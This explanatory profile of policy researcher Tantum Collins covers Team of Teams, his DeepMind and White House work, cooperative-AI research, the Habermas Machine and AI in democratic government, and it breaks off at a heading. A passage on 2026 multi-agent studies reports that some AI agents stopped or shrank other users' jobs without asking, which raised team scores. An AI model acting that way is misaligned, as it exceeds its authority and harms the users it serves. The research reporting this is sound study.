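# Tantum Collins on cooperative AI, democratic government and AI policy

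## Collins's career, Team of Teams and the White House

Tantum Collins, who goes by Teddy, is a researcher and former US official who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and government. He co-wrote the management book *Team of Teams* (2015) with General Stanley McChrystal and two former Navy SEALs. He then spent more than five years at the AI laboratory DeepMind and served twice in the White House under President Joe Biden. In 2020 he co-wrote a research agenda on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can help machines, people and institutions achieve joint gains. His essay series *Democracy on Mars* is about AI in democratic government. He has also written *The Bitter Struggle*, a book on the contest between democracies and autocracies over AI, with Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. Penguin Random House gave it a publication date in November 2026.

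The fullest public account of Collins's career is an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*. He gave it as a private citizen, a few weeks before he returned to the White House. He said he arrived at DeepMind knowing almost nothing about AI, moved through several roles, and finished as a research scientist leading a team called Meta-Research. He also held a non-resident fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2021 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, and he left in 2022 after about a year. According to *Tantum Collins*, a profile by the AI governance research group GovAI, he was due at Harvard for the 2023–24 academic year,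 but his return to the White House interfered with that plan.

That second job was at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security and foreign policy. Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*, his publisher's biography, lists his title there as Director for Technology and National Security but gives no dates. According to the interview, he returned in 2023, and Biden's term ended in January 2025, so he held the job sometime between those dates. According to the same biography, he now runs an AI research start-up, which the publisher does not name.

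Sources on Collins disagree on two small points. GovAI and the podcast give his OSTP title as Assistant Director for Technology Strategy, while the publisher has "Technology Policy". The first is probably right, since both sources for it date from soon after he left the post. CSET's *Tantum Collins* and the podcast date *Team of Teams* to 2014, but the copyright page in McChrystal and colleagues' Penguin edition has 2015. In the introduction, they place the fall of Mosul in early summer 2014 as the book "neared completion", so they evidently finished it that year and published it the next.

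### Team of Teams

McChrystal met Collins at Yale, when Collins, then an undergraduate, took McChrystal's graduate seminar on leadership. He asked Collins to spend his first year after graduation leading the effort to study and write up McChrystal's wartime experience. The other two authors, David Silverman and Chris Fussell, had served with McChrystal, but Collins had not. The reorganisation in the book is therefore McChrystal's story, which Collins helped turn into an argument about organisations in general.

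The story begins in Iraq in 2004, when McChrystal commanded the Joint Special Operations Task Force. The Task Force belonged to Joint Special Operations Command and combined elite military units with analysts from agencies such as the CIA and the FBI. Its enemy, Al Qaeda in Iraq, had less money, less well-trained fighters and home-made bombs. McChrystal and his colleagues open with a small, close-knit team preparing an operation in a Baghdad safe house and improvising around blocked streets and a taken parking space. The reader learns that these are the bombers only when the first car drives into a crowd at the opening of a sewage plant. They killed 35 children that day. Despite its advantages, the Task Force had not stopped them, and such attacks were becoming more frequent. A separate West Point account, the Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*, also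 describes the force as relatively unprepared for this opponent at the start of the campaign.

Deloitte's *Joint Special Operations Task Force*, a case study that draws on the book, describes why the task force was too slow. A unit planned a raid at length, rehearsed it in several simulations, carried it out, gathered what intelligence it could, sent the material away for analysis and waited. By the time the results came back, the situation had changed. Approvals added to the delay because McChrystal was involved in almost every important decision. The units also judged success differently. If soldiers raided a house and the wanted man was out, they counted the raid as a failure, while an analyst might see a rare chance to learn about the enemy's network.

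McChrystal's first remedy was to share information far more widely, which the book calls "shared consciousness". The command moved analysts from Washington to Iraq, where they worked beside the soldiers and sometimes joined the raids. Soldiers photographed anything that might be useful intelligence as soon as a raid ended and sent the pictures straight to specialists. A daily live video briefing grew from a small circle to several thousand participants. Each presenter had four minutes and aimed to talk for only 30 to 60 seconds, leaving the rest for discussion.

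The second step was "empowered execution", which meant pushing decisions down to the people nearest the action. Under the working rule, "go until no", members could act without asking as long as the action served the fight and was neither immoral nor illegal. Even for airstrikes, McChrystal set guidelines and let others decide. Sharing context widely first was supposed to make this delegation safe, because a junior officer who knows only his own unit's business will make poor decisions quickly.

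McChrystal Group's *2014 PPI Annual Symposium* (2014), a slide presentation by McChrystal's consulting firm, shows an increase from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, or from one every other night to ten every night. In an explanation reprinted on the blog Isegoria, McChrystal says the force could capture someone, learn from the capture and go after the next person three times in one night. It had not known about the second and third targets at dusk. Deloitte starts from 10 to 18 raids a month in 2003 and reports a seventeen-fold rise with very little extra staff or money. Measured from ten raids a month, a rise to 300 would be thirty-fold.

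McChrystal and colleagues admit that theirs "isn't a scientific study", and none of this evidence isolates the effect of the reorganisation. Too much changed at once, including where the analysts sat, how fast they received material, and who could watch a raid on live video or approve one. The soldiers also had two more years' experience of Iraq, and the insurgency had grown, which gave them more people to raid. Lamb and Munsing (2011), in *Secret Weapon*, a National Defense University study, treat the teams that hunted high-value targets as an organisational innovation in their own right. No similar force kept the old structure for comparison. The number of raids also measures effort rather than results. By the book's count, more than a thousand Iraqis a month were dying on the streets in the spring of 2006, when the Task Force was near its fastest pace. If Deloitte is right that staff and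 money barely grew, the new way of working probably explains a good part of the quicker pace, but that doesn't show how much it helped Iraq.

Critics have questioned how widely the lesson applies. A reviewer for War on the Rocks (2015) pointed to Afghanistan, McChrystal's next command, where the coalition had more than 40 nations, each with its own interests and restrictions, and found it hard to imagine how a team of teams would have worked there. David Segal, who reviewed the audiobook for the New York Times, thought the central discovery came rather late. He argued that everyone knew after September 11 that the intelligence agencies had not been talking to one another, and that the book does not explain how the military could have forgotten this within a few years. Segal also noted that the book promotes McChrystal's firm.

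### Organisations as a machine-learning problem

Collins told Wiblin and Harris that his team at DeepMind asked how to frame the workings of an organisation as machine learning problems. He also said he had worked on organisations "in a previous life" before AI, very probably a reference to *Team of Teams*, though he did not name it there.

Meta-Research used data about scientific papers to work out which subfields were growing, which universities were producing talent and how laboratories compared. It also built tools for DeepMind's own staff. Team member Adam Liska wrote a recommender that used the company's project-management records to represent each person's interests as a point in a mathematical space, then found the new papers closest to it. Another tool arranged lunches between colleagues who had never worked together. Collins acknowledged that he could prove little about whether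 the tools worked. Staff liked the paper recommender and often clicked through to its suggestions, but DeepMind was too small for the controlled comparisons that a consumer product allows. People also enjoyed the lunches, though he said that might just be because people like lunch. The pairing stopped when COVID arrived.

The tools reflected Collins's theory that organisations mostly match people with projects, information, resources and one another, and get worse at it as they grow. He borrows two terms from information retrieval. Precision is the share of what reaches a person that is relevant, and recall is the share of what is relevant that reaches them. Staff in large organisations complain about both, because they sit through pointless meetings and still miss important memos. Collins said he would be "shocked" if the most successful organisations of 2035 looked anything like today's.

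This can be compared with the Task Force's practice in Iraq, though the comparison is an inference here and not Collins's own. The Task Force achieved high recall by broadcasting nearly everything to nearly everyone, and the four-minute limit kept the wasted attention bearable. A good recommender would in principle raise recall without the broadcast. In the book, McChrystal and colleagues warn that "Big Data" will give no relief from the need to keep adapting. Collins was more hopeful in 2023 about what data could do for managers, which is in some tension with that warning. The subject also came up that year when he appeared on Unsupervised Learning, a technology podcast. Its hosts list "better orgs" among the things they discussed AI making possible, along with direct democracy and state-driven economic planning.

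He also imagined a darker outcome, in which software sends workers from task to task with a different partner every day. This would combine the dehumanising side of Frederick Taylor's factory management with a loss of solidarity. He pointed out that gig work was once promoted just as optimistically. Part of the danger is technical. A firm can count lines of code far more easily than it can measure how someone will feel about the job after 18 months, and a system that maximises what is easy to measure will move away from what anyone wanted. The other part is that a firm that can replace workers cheaply may have no incentive to care whether they are happy.

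### Who handled AI in the White House

In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Collins described the White House's AI work as split between two bodies. OSTP did the longer-range thinking, such as planning how the government should approach a field of research. It had a small AI group, a national security team (where Collins worked) and a science and society team. The last of these produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of what people should be able to expect from automated systems. The NSC had its own technology team and was closer to senior leaders' decisions, which gave it more immediate influence but less time to think ahead. Collins called these "huge generalisations", and he had not yet worked at the NSC when he made them.

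Outside the White House, AI policy also involved the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the National Science Foundation, which funds research. The Department of Energy, which Collins had once supposed was mainly about wind farms, runs the national laboratories and much of the country's nuclear security work, and has a correspondingly large budget. No clear body coordinated all these agencies. AI was new to government and so general that it cut across every existing division of labour.

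Wiblin asked Collins what would happen if someone had to enter a laboratory to stop a dangerous AI system. Collins warned that he had never worked on this, but thought the response would depend on the kind of incident. One set of officials would handle a software vulnerability, while another would respond to physical harm, which could involve anyone from the local fire department to the National Guard. He expected that somebody could act, after much initial confusion about who should do so and under which law.

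By early December 2026, three years after the interview, members of Congress had made proposals that bear on this gap, though none had become law. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in strictness. Trahan's bill has no binding federal safety standards, Schiff's would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

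Any of the three would largely answer Wiblin's question, because one office would have both the expertise and the power to stop a model. But a regulator would not do the job of the coordinator that Collins found missing, and it might add another body to coordinate. An office in Commerce could give orders to AI companies, but it would have no obvious authority over how the Pentagon buys AI, what the National Science Foundation funds or what the NSC puts in front of the president.

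There is little public record of what Collins himself did in these jobs. According to GovAI, he oversaw a portfolio on AI and national security at OSTP, and in the interview he mentions a fair amount of work with the European Union on AI and no briefings to Congress. For the NSC years there is little beyond his title and the publisher's line that he and Buchanan "helped shape President Biden's decisions", which is advertising copy and names no decision. The most prominent AI document of that period is the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024), on AI in national security, which went to the heads of departments and agencies in October 2024. Someone with his job title could well have worked on it, but this is a guess, and no known public account ties him to it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes a more senior member of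 the NSC staff, Maher Bitar, on the subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in June 2026 that President Trump had rescinded and replaced the memorandum.

### Translating between engineers and officials

Collins told Wiblin and Harris that a newcomer at Google could learn almost everything from documents and videos. In Washington, people kept the knowledge in their heads and shared it over coffee with newcomers who had the right introduction. The organisation chart was misleading because some dull-sounding offices were very powerful. Most White House staff stayed only 12 to 24 months and took what they had learned with them. Collins thought a plain written guide to getting things done in Washington would be invaluable to people arriving from technology companies.

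Technical experts and officials are divided partly by language, and Collins's advice to the experts starts there. He advises them to read political news and some policy documents to learn how officials describe things, to cut jargon and philosophical abstraction, and to tie their point to something concrete and to incentives the listener already has. An official who hears that an AI might kill everyone in order to make paperclips will probably stop listening, but the same official has spent years working on terrorists and biological weapons, and knows very well what happens when an agent pursues a target its principal set badly.

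He also suggested that, because officials already worry about Chinese competition, an advocate could present leadership in AI safety as a source of national scientific prestige. He said this takes some willingness to "cheapen yourself" and that one should not push it too far. One drawback, which he did not spell out, is that an official who supports safety research as a way to beat China has a reason to drop it when it seems to slow the United States down.

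Officials most needed to understand how fast the research changes. A few years before the interview, leading laboratories concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, mostly in simulated worlds. By 2023 nearly all the attention had moved to large language models, which learn from text and can read, write and converse. A law that treats those models as all of AI could be out of date within two years.

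Collins also thought that language models could do some of the translating. He had studied languages intensively, and he saw the gap between a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer as much like the gap between speakers of two languages. He proposed further training a model to explain technical ideas to people with a given professional background. Distant fields often have tools that serve similar purposes, and a model trained on a wide range of writing from both might find the overlap and base its explanation on it. General-purpose chatbots now attempt this on request, without special training. Someone who knows both fields still has to check the result, because neither the lawyer nor the engineer can judge whether the other's field is represented accurately.

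## Research on cooperation and group decisions

Collins's team at DeepMind built tools to help the people in one company work together. He was also the fourth of eight authors on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), a research agenda that dealt with cooperation in general and proposed making it a field of its own within AI research. Allan Dafoe, the first author, was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and the other seven were at DeepMind. The paper doesn't show which ideas were Collins's, so its arguments should be credited to the group.

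The authors thought AI research had focused too much on games that one side wins and the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player poker produced famous results, partly because such games are mathematically convenient, but they give a system no chance to learn to cooperate. The authors also distinguished their field from alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its user intends. Two perfectly aligned assistants can still get in each other's way if their users want different things.

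### Why capable players miss a joint gain

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this happens. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

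If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row loses 0.5 by cooperating and gets 0 by defecting. Defecting is half a point better either way, and Column has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Neither has miscalculated, so a cleverer player would do no better. Talking would not help either, because each could promise to cooperate and still gain by breaking the promise.

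Dafoe and colleagues divide what cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In their example of a failure of understanding, two researchers are choosing between two problems. One strongly prefers the first, while the other will happily work on either as long as they work together. If the easy-going researcher doesn't know the other's preference, they may end up working apart for no reason. More understanding can also do harm. If both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma know how many rounds remain, and each knows that the other knows, they can reason backwards from the last round and defect from the start.

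Communication works well when nobody gains by lying, but badly in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that she is going straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard. The open problem is how to make honest messages believable when interests conflict. The paper suggests, among other things, cryptographic tools that let someone share data for one narrow purpose and keep it private otherwise.

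A commitment would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row could bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column would get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Such conditional promises are powerful but hard to construct. One attempt is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same. The authors want AI researchers to develop languages for writing such contracts and better ways to predict how others will respond to them.

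The paper uses "institutions" broadly to mean the norms and rules that change the game itself. The authors proposed that people could state what they want from an institution and leave the design to an AI system. They expected such designs to perform better but to be harder to understand, and they asked whether people value democratic voting for its results or for its simplicity and transparency. Growing mistrust of elections in several countries suggested to them that simplicity matters a lot.

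The authors also warn that better cooperation helps the people who cooperate but can hurt everyone else. Criminals use reputation systems on the dark web to trade with one another, and firms that let software set their prices may end up colluding without exchanging a message. The same skills can also be used for coercion, since a negotiator who understands the other side knows its weaknesses, and whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Cooperation sometimes depends on coercion, because people often keep agreements only when they expect punishment for breaking them.

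Dafoe and colleagues still expect large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue mainly that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperation add up. They point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because the leaders who have them became more cautious. This is weak support, since a single nuclear war would overturn it. The argument also depends heavily on the gains being widely shared, because nothing would cancel the advantage of a company or government that acquired the skill well before the rest.

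### Democratic AI

DeepMind researchers later tried using AI to design an institution. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked whether a system could invent a way of sharing money that people would vote for. The preprint cites the agenda Collins co-wrote, but its acknowledgements do not name him and he is not one of the paper's eleven authors.

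The experiment used an investment game for four players. In every round one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns what participants do into an outcome, divides it among the players.

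Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and the others have 4 each. The rich player puts in 6, one poorer player puts in all 4, and the other two put in nothing. The 10 coins in the fund become 16. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round, including any they kept back, under the three standard rules that the researchers compared with the AI.

| Player | Equal split ("strict egalitarian") | By coins put in ("libertarian") | By share of own coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") |
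|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, puts in 6 of 10 | 8 | 13.6 | 10 |
| Poorer, puts in 4 of 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Two others, put in 0 of 4 | 8 each | 4 each | 4 each |

An equal split leaves the generous poorer player with half as much as the two who gave nothing. Unsurprisingly, contributions fell over time when real people played under this rule. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in, which encourages giving but keeps the rich player well ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they gave. The rich player gave 60% and the poorer one 100%, so they get 6 and 10 of the 16 coins. Under this rule poorer players learned to contribute more, but in unequal games the rich player did not.

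To find a better rule, the researchers first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, because training with live players would have been too slow and expensive. They tested the result on new people, added the data and repeated the process. In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid game.

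The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who put in less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. It won 66.2% of votes against the equal split, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, so neither was reliably preferred. The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal games, that rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players suffered. In the preprint's last experiment, 61 former players trained for about an hour to share out the money themselves and earned £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the former players' decisions by 63.3% to 36.7%.

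However, a rule can win a vote without being just or even democratic. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) describe the method in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* as essentially experimental economics with machine learning added. They argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organised groups and discussion in which people's preferences may change, all of which are missing from a system that adds up existing preferences.

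Koster and colleagues had already conceded part of this in the preprint, where they acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest building protections for minorities into what the system maximises, much as constitutions protect them. They describe their work as a research method, not "AI government", and say that elected people should decide what to put into practice. They add that the majority problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, but this doesn't address policies whose losers are both few and poor. The game also assigned wealth at random, so nobody could claim to have earned it, which removes much of what people disagree about in debates over tax.

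Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the use of machine learning to design auctions and tax policies as well as rules for sharing.

### The Habermas Machine

Collins is ninth of twelve authors on a later DeepMind study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which used AI to help people agree on a text. The paper credits him and nine others with methodology, but does not credit him with the original idea, running the experiments or writing. Its system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and may change their minds before a decision.

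A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately writes a short opinion. A large language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a counting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The system repeats these steps several times to produce a few statements, which the participants then rank themselves. They critique the winner, the system drafts revised statements from the critiques, and the group ranks again. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

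In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a good professional mediator. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

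The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, and in the first set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change. But when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged in a similar way. The researchers therefore suggest that the cause may be the method, in which a mediator hears each person privately and then proposes a text, rather than anything special about AI.

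Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

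Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the outcomes the study reports were also its measure of success. The objection is fair for the statements, since the researchers trained the system to win approval and then found that people approved. It applies less to the change in opinion, because the training did not reward that change and the comparison groups did not show it.

A more serious problem is that the participants never spoke to one another. They gave their reasons to a machine and got back a text, and agreeing on a text is not the same as deliberating. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the study, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method loses body language and the chance to build relationships, but they reply that someone may endorse a statement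 as a fair record of disagreement without sharing every view in it. They also admit that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They say any real use should be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. Their trial with a representative group left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears.

The machine's predictions of how people would vote also carry a risk. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The machine would then count some votes less accurately than others, and the people affected might never know. Participants' own rankings limit the damage, but participants can only rank statements the machine has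 already selected.

### Teams of AI agents in 2026

In their 2020 research agenda, Dafoe and colleagues thought the hardest problem in communication might be giving people and machines enough shared background to understand each other. Large language models have since solved much of it, and AI agents now write to one another in plain English. Large teams of agents can also do remarkable work on a single goal, and Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an example. Their own experiments study agents that serve different people, the situation that most concerned Dafoe and colleagues. The experiments are evidence about that problem, but the paper does not cite the 2020 agenda, so it does not show that the agenda was influential.

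They compared a single agent that served everyone, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group bookings and meal orders, and a queue for adding code to a shared project. The models were able to handle every individual request. With the computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

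As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher, so a team can improve its overall score by treating some of its users badly.

In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agents had a common language and a working channel, and the one that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request. But it often acted too soon, as the request had reached its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases by the time it committed.

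Paliskara and colleagues found that simple rules, which are small institutions in the 2020 paper's terms, helped a good deal. When they reran failed bookings with Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. In the clinic, three added instructions, including one to book each patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For the computing budget, a team leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

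*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested another remedy, putting a different number in each agent's instructions. Each group had nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups of a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average with no number, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The agents' choices added up to almost the same totals whether the numbers matched or differed, so the gain came from spreading the choices better within each group. A Gemini model also improved with different numbers, but a model called Haiku made the same choice every time.

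These results support the agenda's claim that skill in individual tasks does not guarantee cooperation, but they provide less evidence about its hardest cases. The users in *Worse Together* wanted different things but had plenty of room for compromise. A coordinator also works only if everyone is willing to trust the same agent with their requests, and rival firms or governments may be unwilling to do so. Paliskara and colleagues warn that many shared workspaces will have no team leader and no agreed instructions.

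## How AI could help citizens guide government

Teams of AI agents that serve different people work better with good rules, and human societies have long relied on governments to make and enforce theirs. The essays Collins has written on his own are also about government. In 2023 he told Wiblin and Harris that he had spent the previous six months on whether technologies such as machine learning could help governments achieve the goals of democracy.

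Collins compared how many decisions a government makes with how much binding guidance the public gives it. Wiblin pointed out that eighteenth-century states knew little about most of their territory and could not have run a modern health service. Today's governments do far more, but people vote about as often as they used to. Collins expected AI to increase state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, by improving its predictions and helping it manage complicated systems that it had previously left alone. Citizens would then have even less say over each decision, unless AI also gave them better ways to guide the state. He thought AI could provide these, but only with deliberate research.

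### How much information a ballot carries

Some arithmetic, though not Collins's own, illustrates the point. A choice among k candidates carries at most log₂(k) bits of information, where one bit can answer a yes-or-no question. A two-way vote carries at most 1 bit, and a vote among eight candidates at most 3. One two-way election every four years therefore gives the government at most a quarter of a bit per voter per year. The real figure is usually lower, because predictable votes carry less information. A two-way vote that an observer could predict with 90% confidence carries about 0.47 bits on average. By comparison, a voter needs 10 bits to answer ten yes-or-no policy questions, which have 1,024 possible sets of answers.

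This leaves out protests, court cases, the press and opinion polls, all of which give governments a good deal of information. Collins argues in *Democracy on Mars 3* that polls don't bind anyone and that even a dictator can run them. But courts do bind governments, and a lawsuit contains much more than one bit. The number of bits also doesn't measure power, since a single bit from each voter can remove a government. The public's guidance has been somewhat less constant than Collins suggests, because extending the vote to women and other excluded groups greatly increased the number of people who give it. His comparison is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured either side of it.

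### Aligning the state

Collins likened the problem to AI alignment. The more capable an AI system becomes, the more it matters that it pursues the right goals, and he thought the same was true of governments. In both cases it is hard to write down what one wants, and this difficulty was also part of his worry about software that manages workers.

The comparison works less well when citizens disagree. A state that followed the majority perfectly could still persecute everyone else. In *Democracy on Mars 5*, a preview of an unfinished essay, Collins accepts that democracy also requires human rights, minority rights and individual freedoms. He asks how new tools should change the balance between these and popular sovereignty, the principle that government acts on the will of its citizens. He also notes that better guidance could allow a much larger state, one that oversees many dealings people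 now consider private. The number of decisions would then grow again, and the original problem might return.

When Wiblin asked which outcomes short of extinction worried him most, Collins chose autocratic lock-in, in which AI makes autocratic rule very hard to reverse, though he didn't insist it was the worst. He feared that countries might let their institutions drift and discover too late that autocracies had grown stronger relative to democracies. Wiblin suggested this could happen through software that checks every message and listens through the microphones in almost every room. An autocrat can use such tools immediately, while a democracy has to work out how citizens will control them.

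Some of this has begun. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average also rose, from 86 to 91, but that means less because the average itself went up. In 2021, a few repressive states, led by China, carried out most AI-based repression. Since then, falling costs have made the tools available to governments with less capacity. Their agents can use them to search messages, bank records and location data much faster than by hand. The scores also cover censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, so they don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

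Opponents of these governments also have new tools. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and opened channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. Young protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. Digital technology therefore doesn't make every government with autocratic habits permanent. But the tools Feldstein and Joshi describe in these cases are mostly phones and social media, and none of the three countries was as closed as China or North Korea.

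In a 2023 interview, Collins said he was "certainly not worried in the medium term" about the US or the UK becoming autocratic. He worried more that they would miss chances to make government both more effective and more democratic. It isn't clear whether he has changed his mind. Penguin Random House's description of *The Bitter Struggle* sounds more anxious, saying the "deepest challenge" is the conflict AI will force within democracies, for example between security and liberty. But this is a publisher's summary of a book with two authors, and it contains no forecast about either country.

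Other writers are more worried about established democracies. Feldstein and Joshi name the United States and Italy among the countries where digital repression has risen from a low level. In an ECPS interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree. An essay co-written by the political theorist Danielle Allen, summarised in Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, lists the collapse of democratic control over key state functions among the main dangers. Collins makes a similar argument. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) predicts that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains. A country could go far in that direction and still hold elections,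 so Collins's forecast might be correct but not very reassuring.

### Democracy on Mars

Collins's thought experiment starts with about a hundred people on the first ship to settle Mars. They have today's technology but no institutions, and must design a government. Collins assumes that the settlement is rich and asks whether a society could make the essays' designs for government work with capabilities that will exist soon. Wiblin and Harris listed the series in October 2023, but it remains unfinished, with the fourth post, on state capacity, and the fifth published as previews. Collins has therefore explained in detail how citizens might guide a government, but has said much less about how AI would strengthen one.

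Designing a government for Mars makes it easier to discuss ideas that would be divisive at home. According to a Financial Times column quoted in Democracy Chronicles' *Designing Mars Democracy*, the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore asked her students to write a Martian constitution after earlier exercises on the American one had sometimes ended in disagreements they couldn't resolve. The drawback is that the Martian exercise leaves out the existing parties, courts and companies that might have to give up power in a real reform.

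#### An adviser for each voter

One of Collins's examples is a voter who wants lower taxes and better local schools. Before an election, she could talk to an AI adviser about her tax bill or the leaking roof at her son's school, without knowing any policy language. The adviser would go through the relevant research, show her what a tax cut would mean for the school budget, and ask what she would give up. It would also ask about her broader principles and point out where they conflict with her other answers. She could then adjust one or the other until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If she decided that she could do without a tax cut as long as the money went to teachers, but didn't want to pay more tax, the adviser would tell her which candidate came closest to that view.

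Collins compares an AI adviser for citizens to a doctor whose patient wants a non-invasive treatment, a fast recovery and few side effects. The doctor explains that these goals conflict, finds out how much each one matters to the patient and recommends a treatment. Wealthy people buy this kind of help with investments and buildings, but almost nobody has it for politics. Collins thinks it could answer the old objection that the public knows too little to vote well, because voters know a great deal about their own lives and the adviser would supply the policy knowledge. An alternative called futarchy would let voters choose goals and leave the factual predictions to betting markets. Collins doubts that people can cleanly separate their values from their factual beliefs in this way, and thinks a long conversation may be a better way to do it.

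The same conversation could change her mind in ways she doesn't notice. If the adviser keeps returning to the cost of tax cuts, it may be helping her face a contradiction or talking her out of a view she was entitled to hold. Collins concedes that there may be no clear line between the two, even in theory. He also worries that the adviser could give worse suggestions to people from marginalised groups, through tampering or lack of foresight. Testers could catch some of this by describing the same views in different dialects and comparing the recommendations, but they would still need to agree on what a good recommendation is. Each voter would see only her own conversation, yet a slight bias in a popular adviser could shift millions of votes.

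Fact-checking is a safer use of such a system because people can look up the evidence it cites. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes a good scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and against their earlier statements. This would help our voter if a candidate promised her both the tax cut and the teachers.

#### More votes on narrower questions

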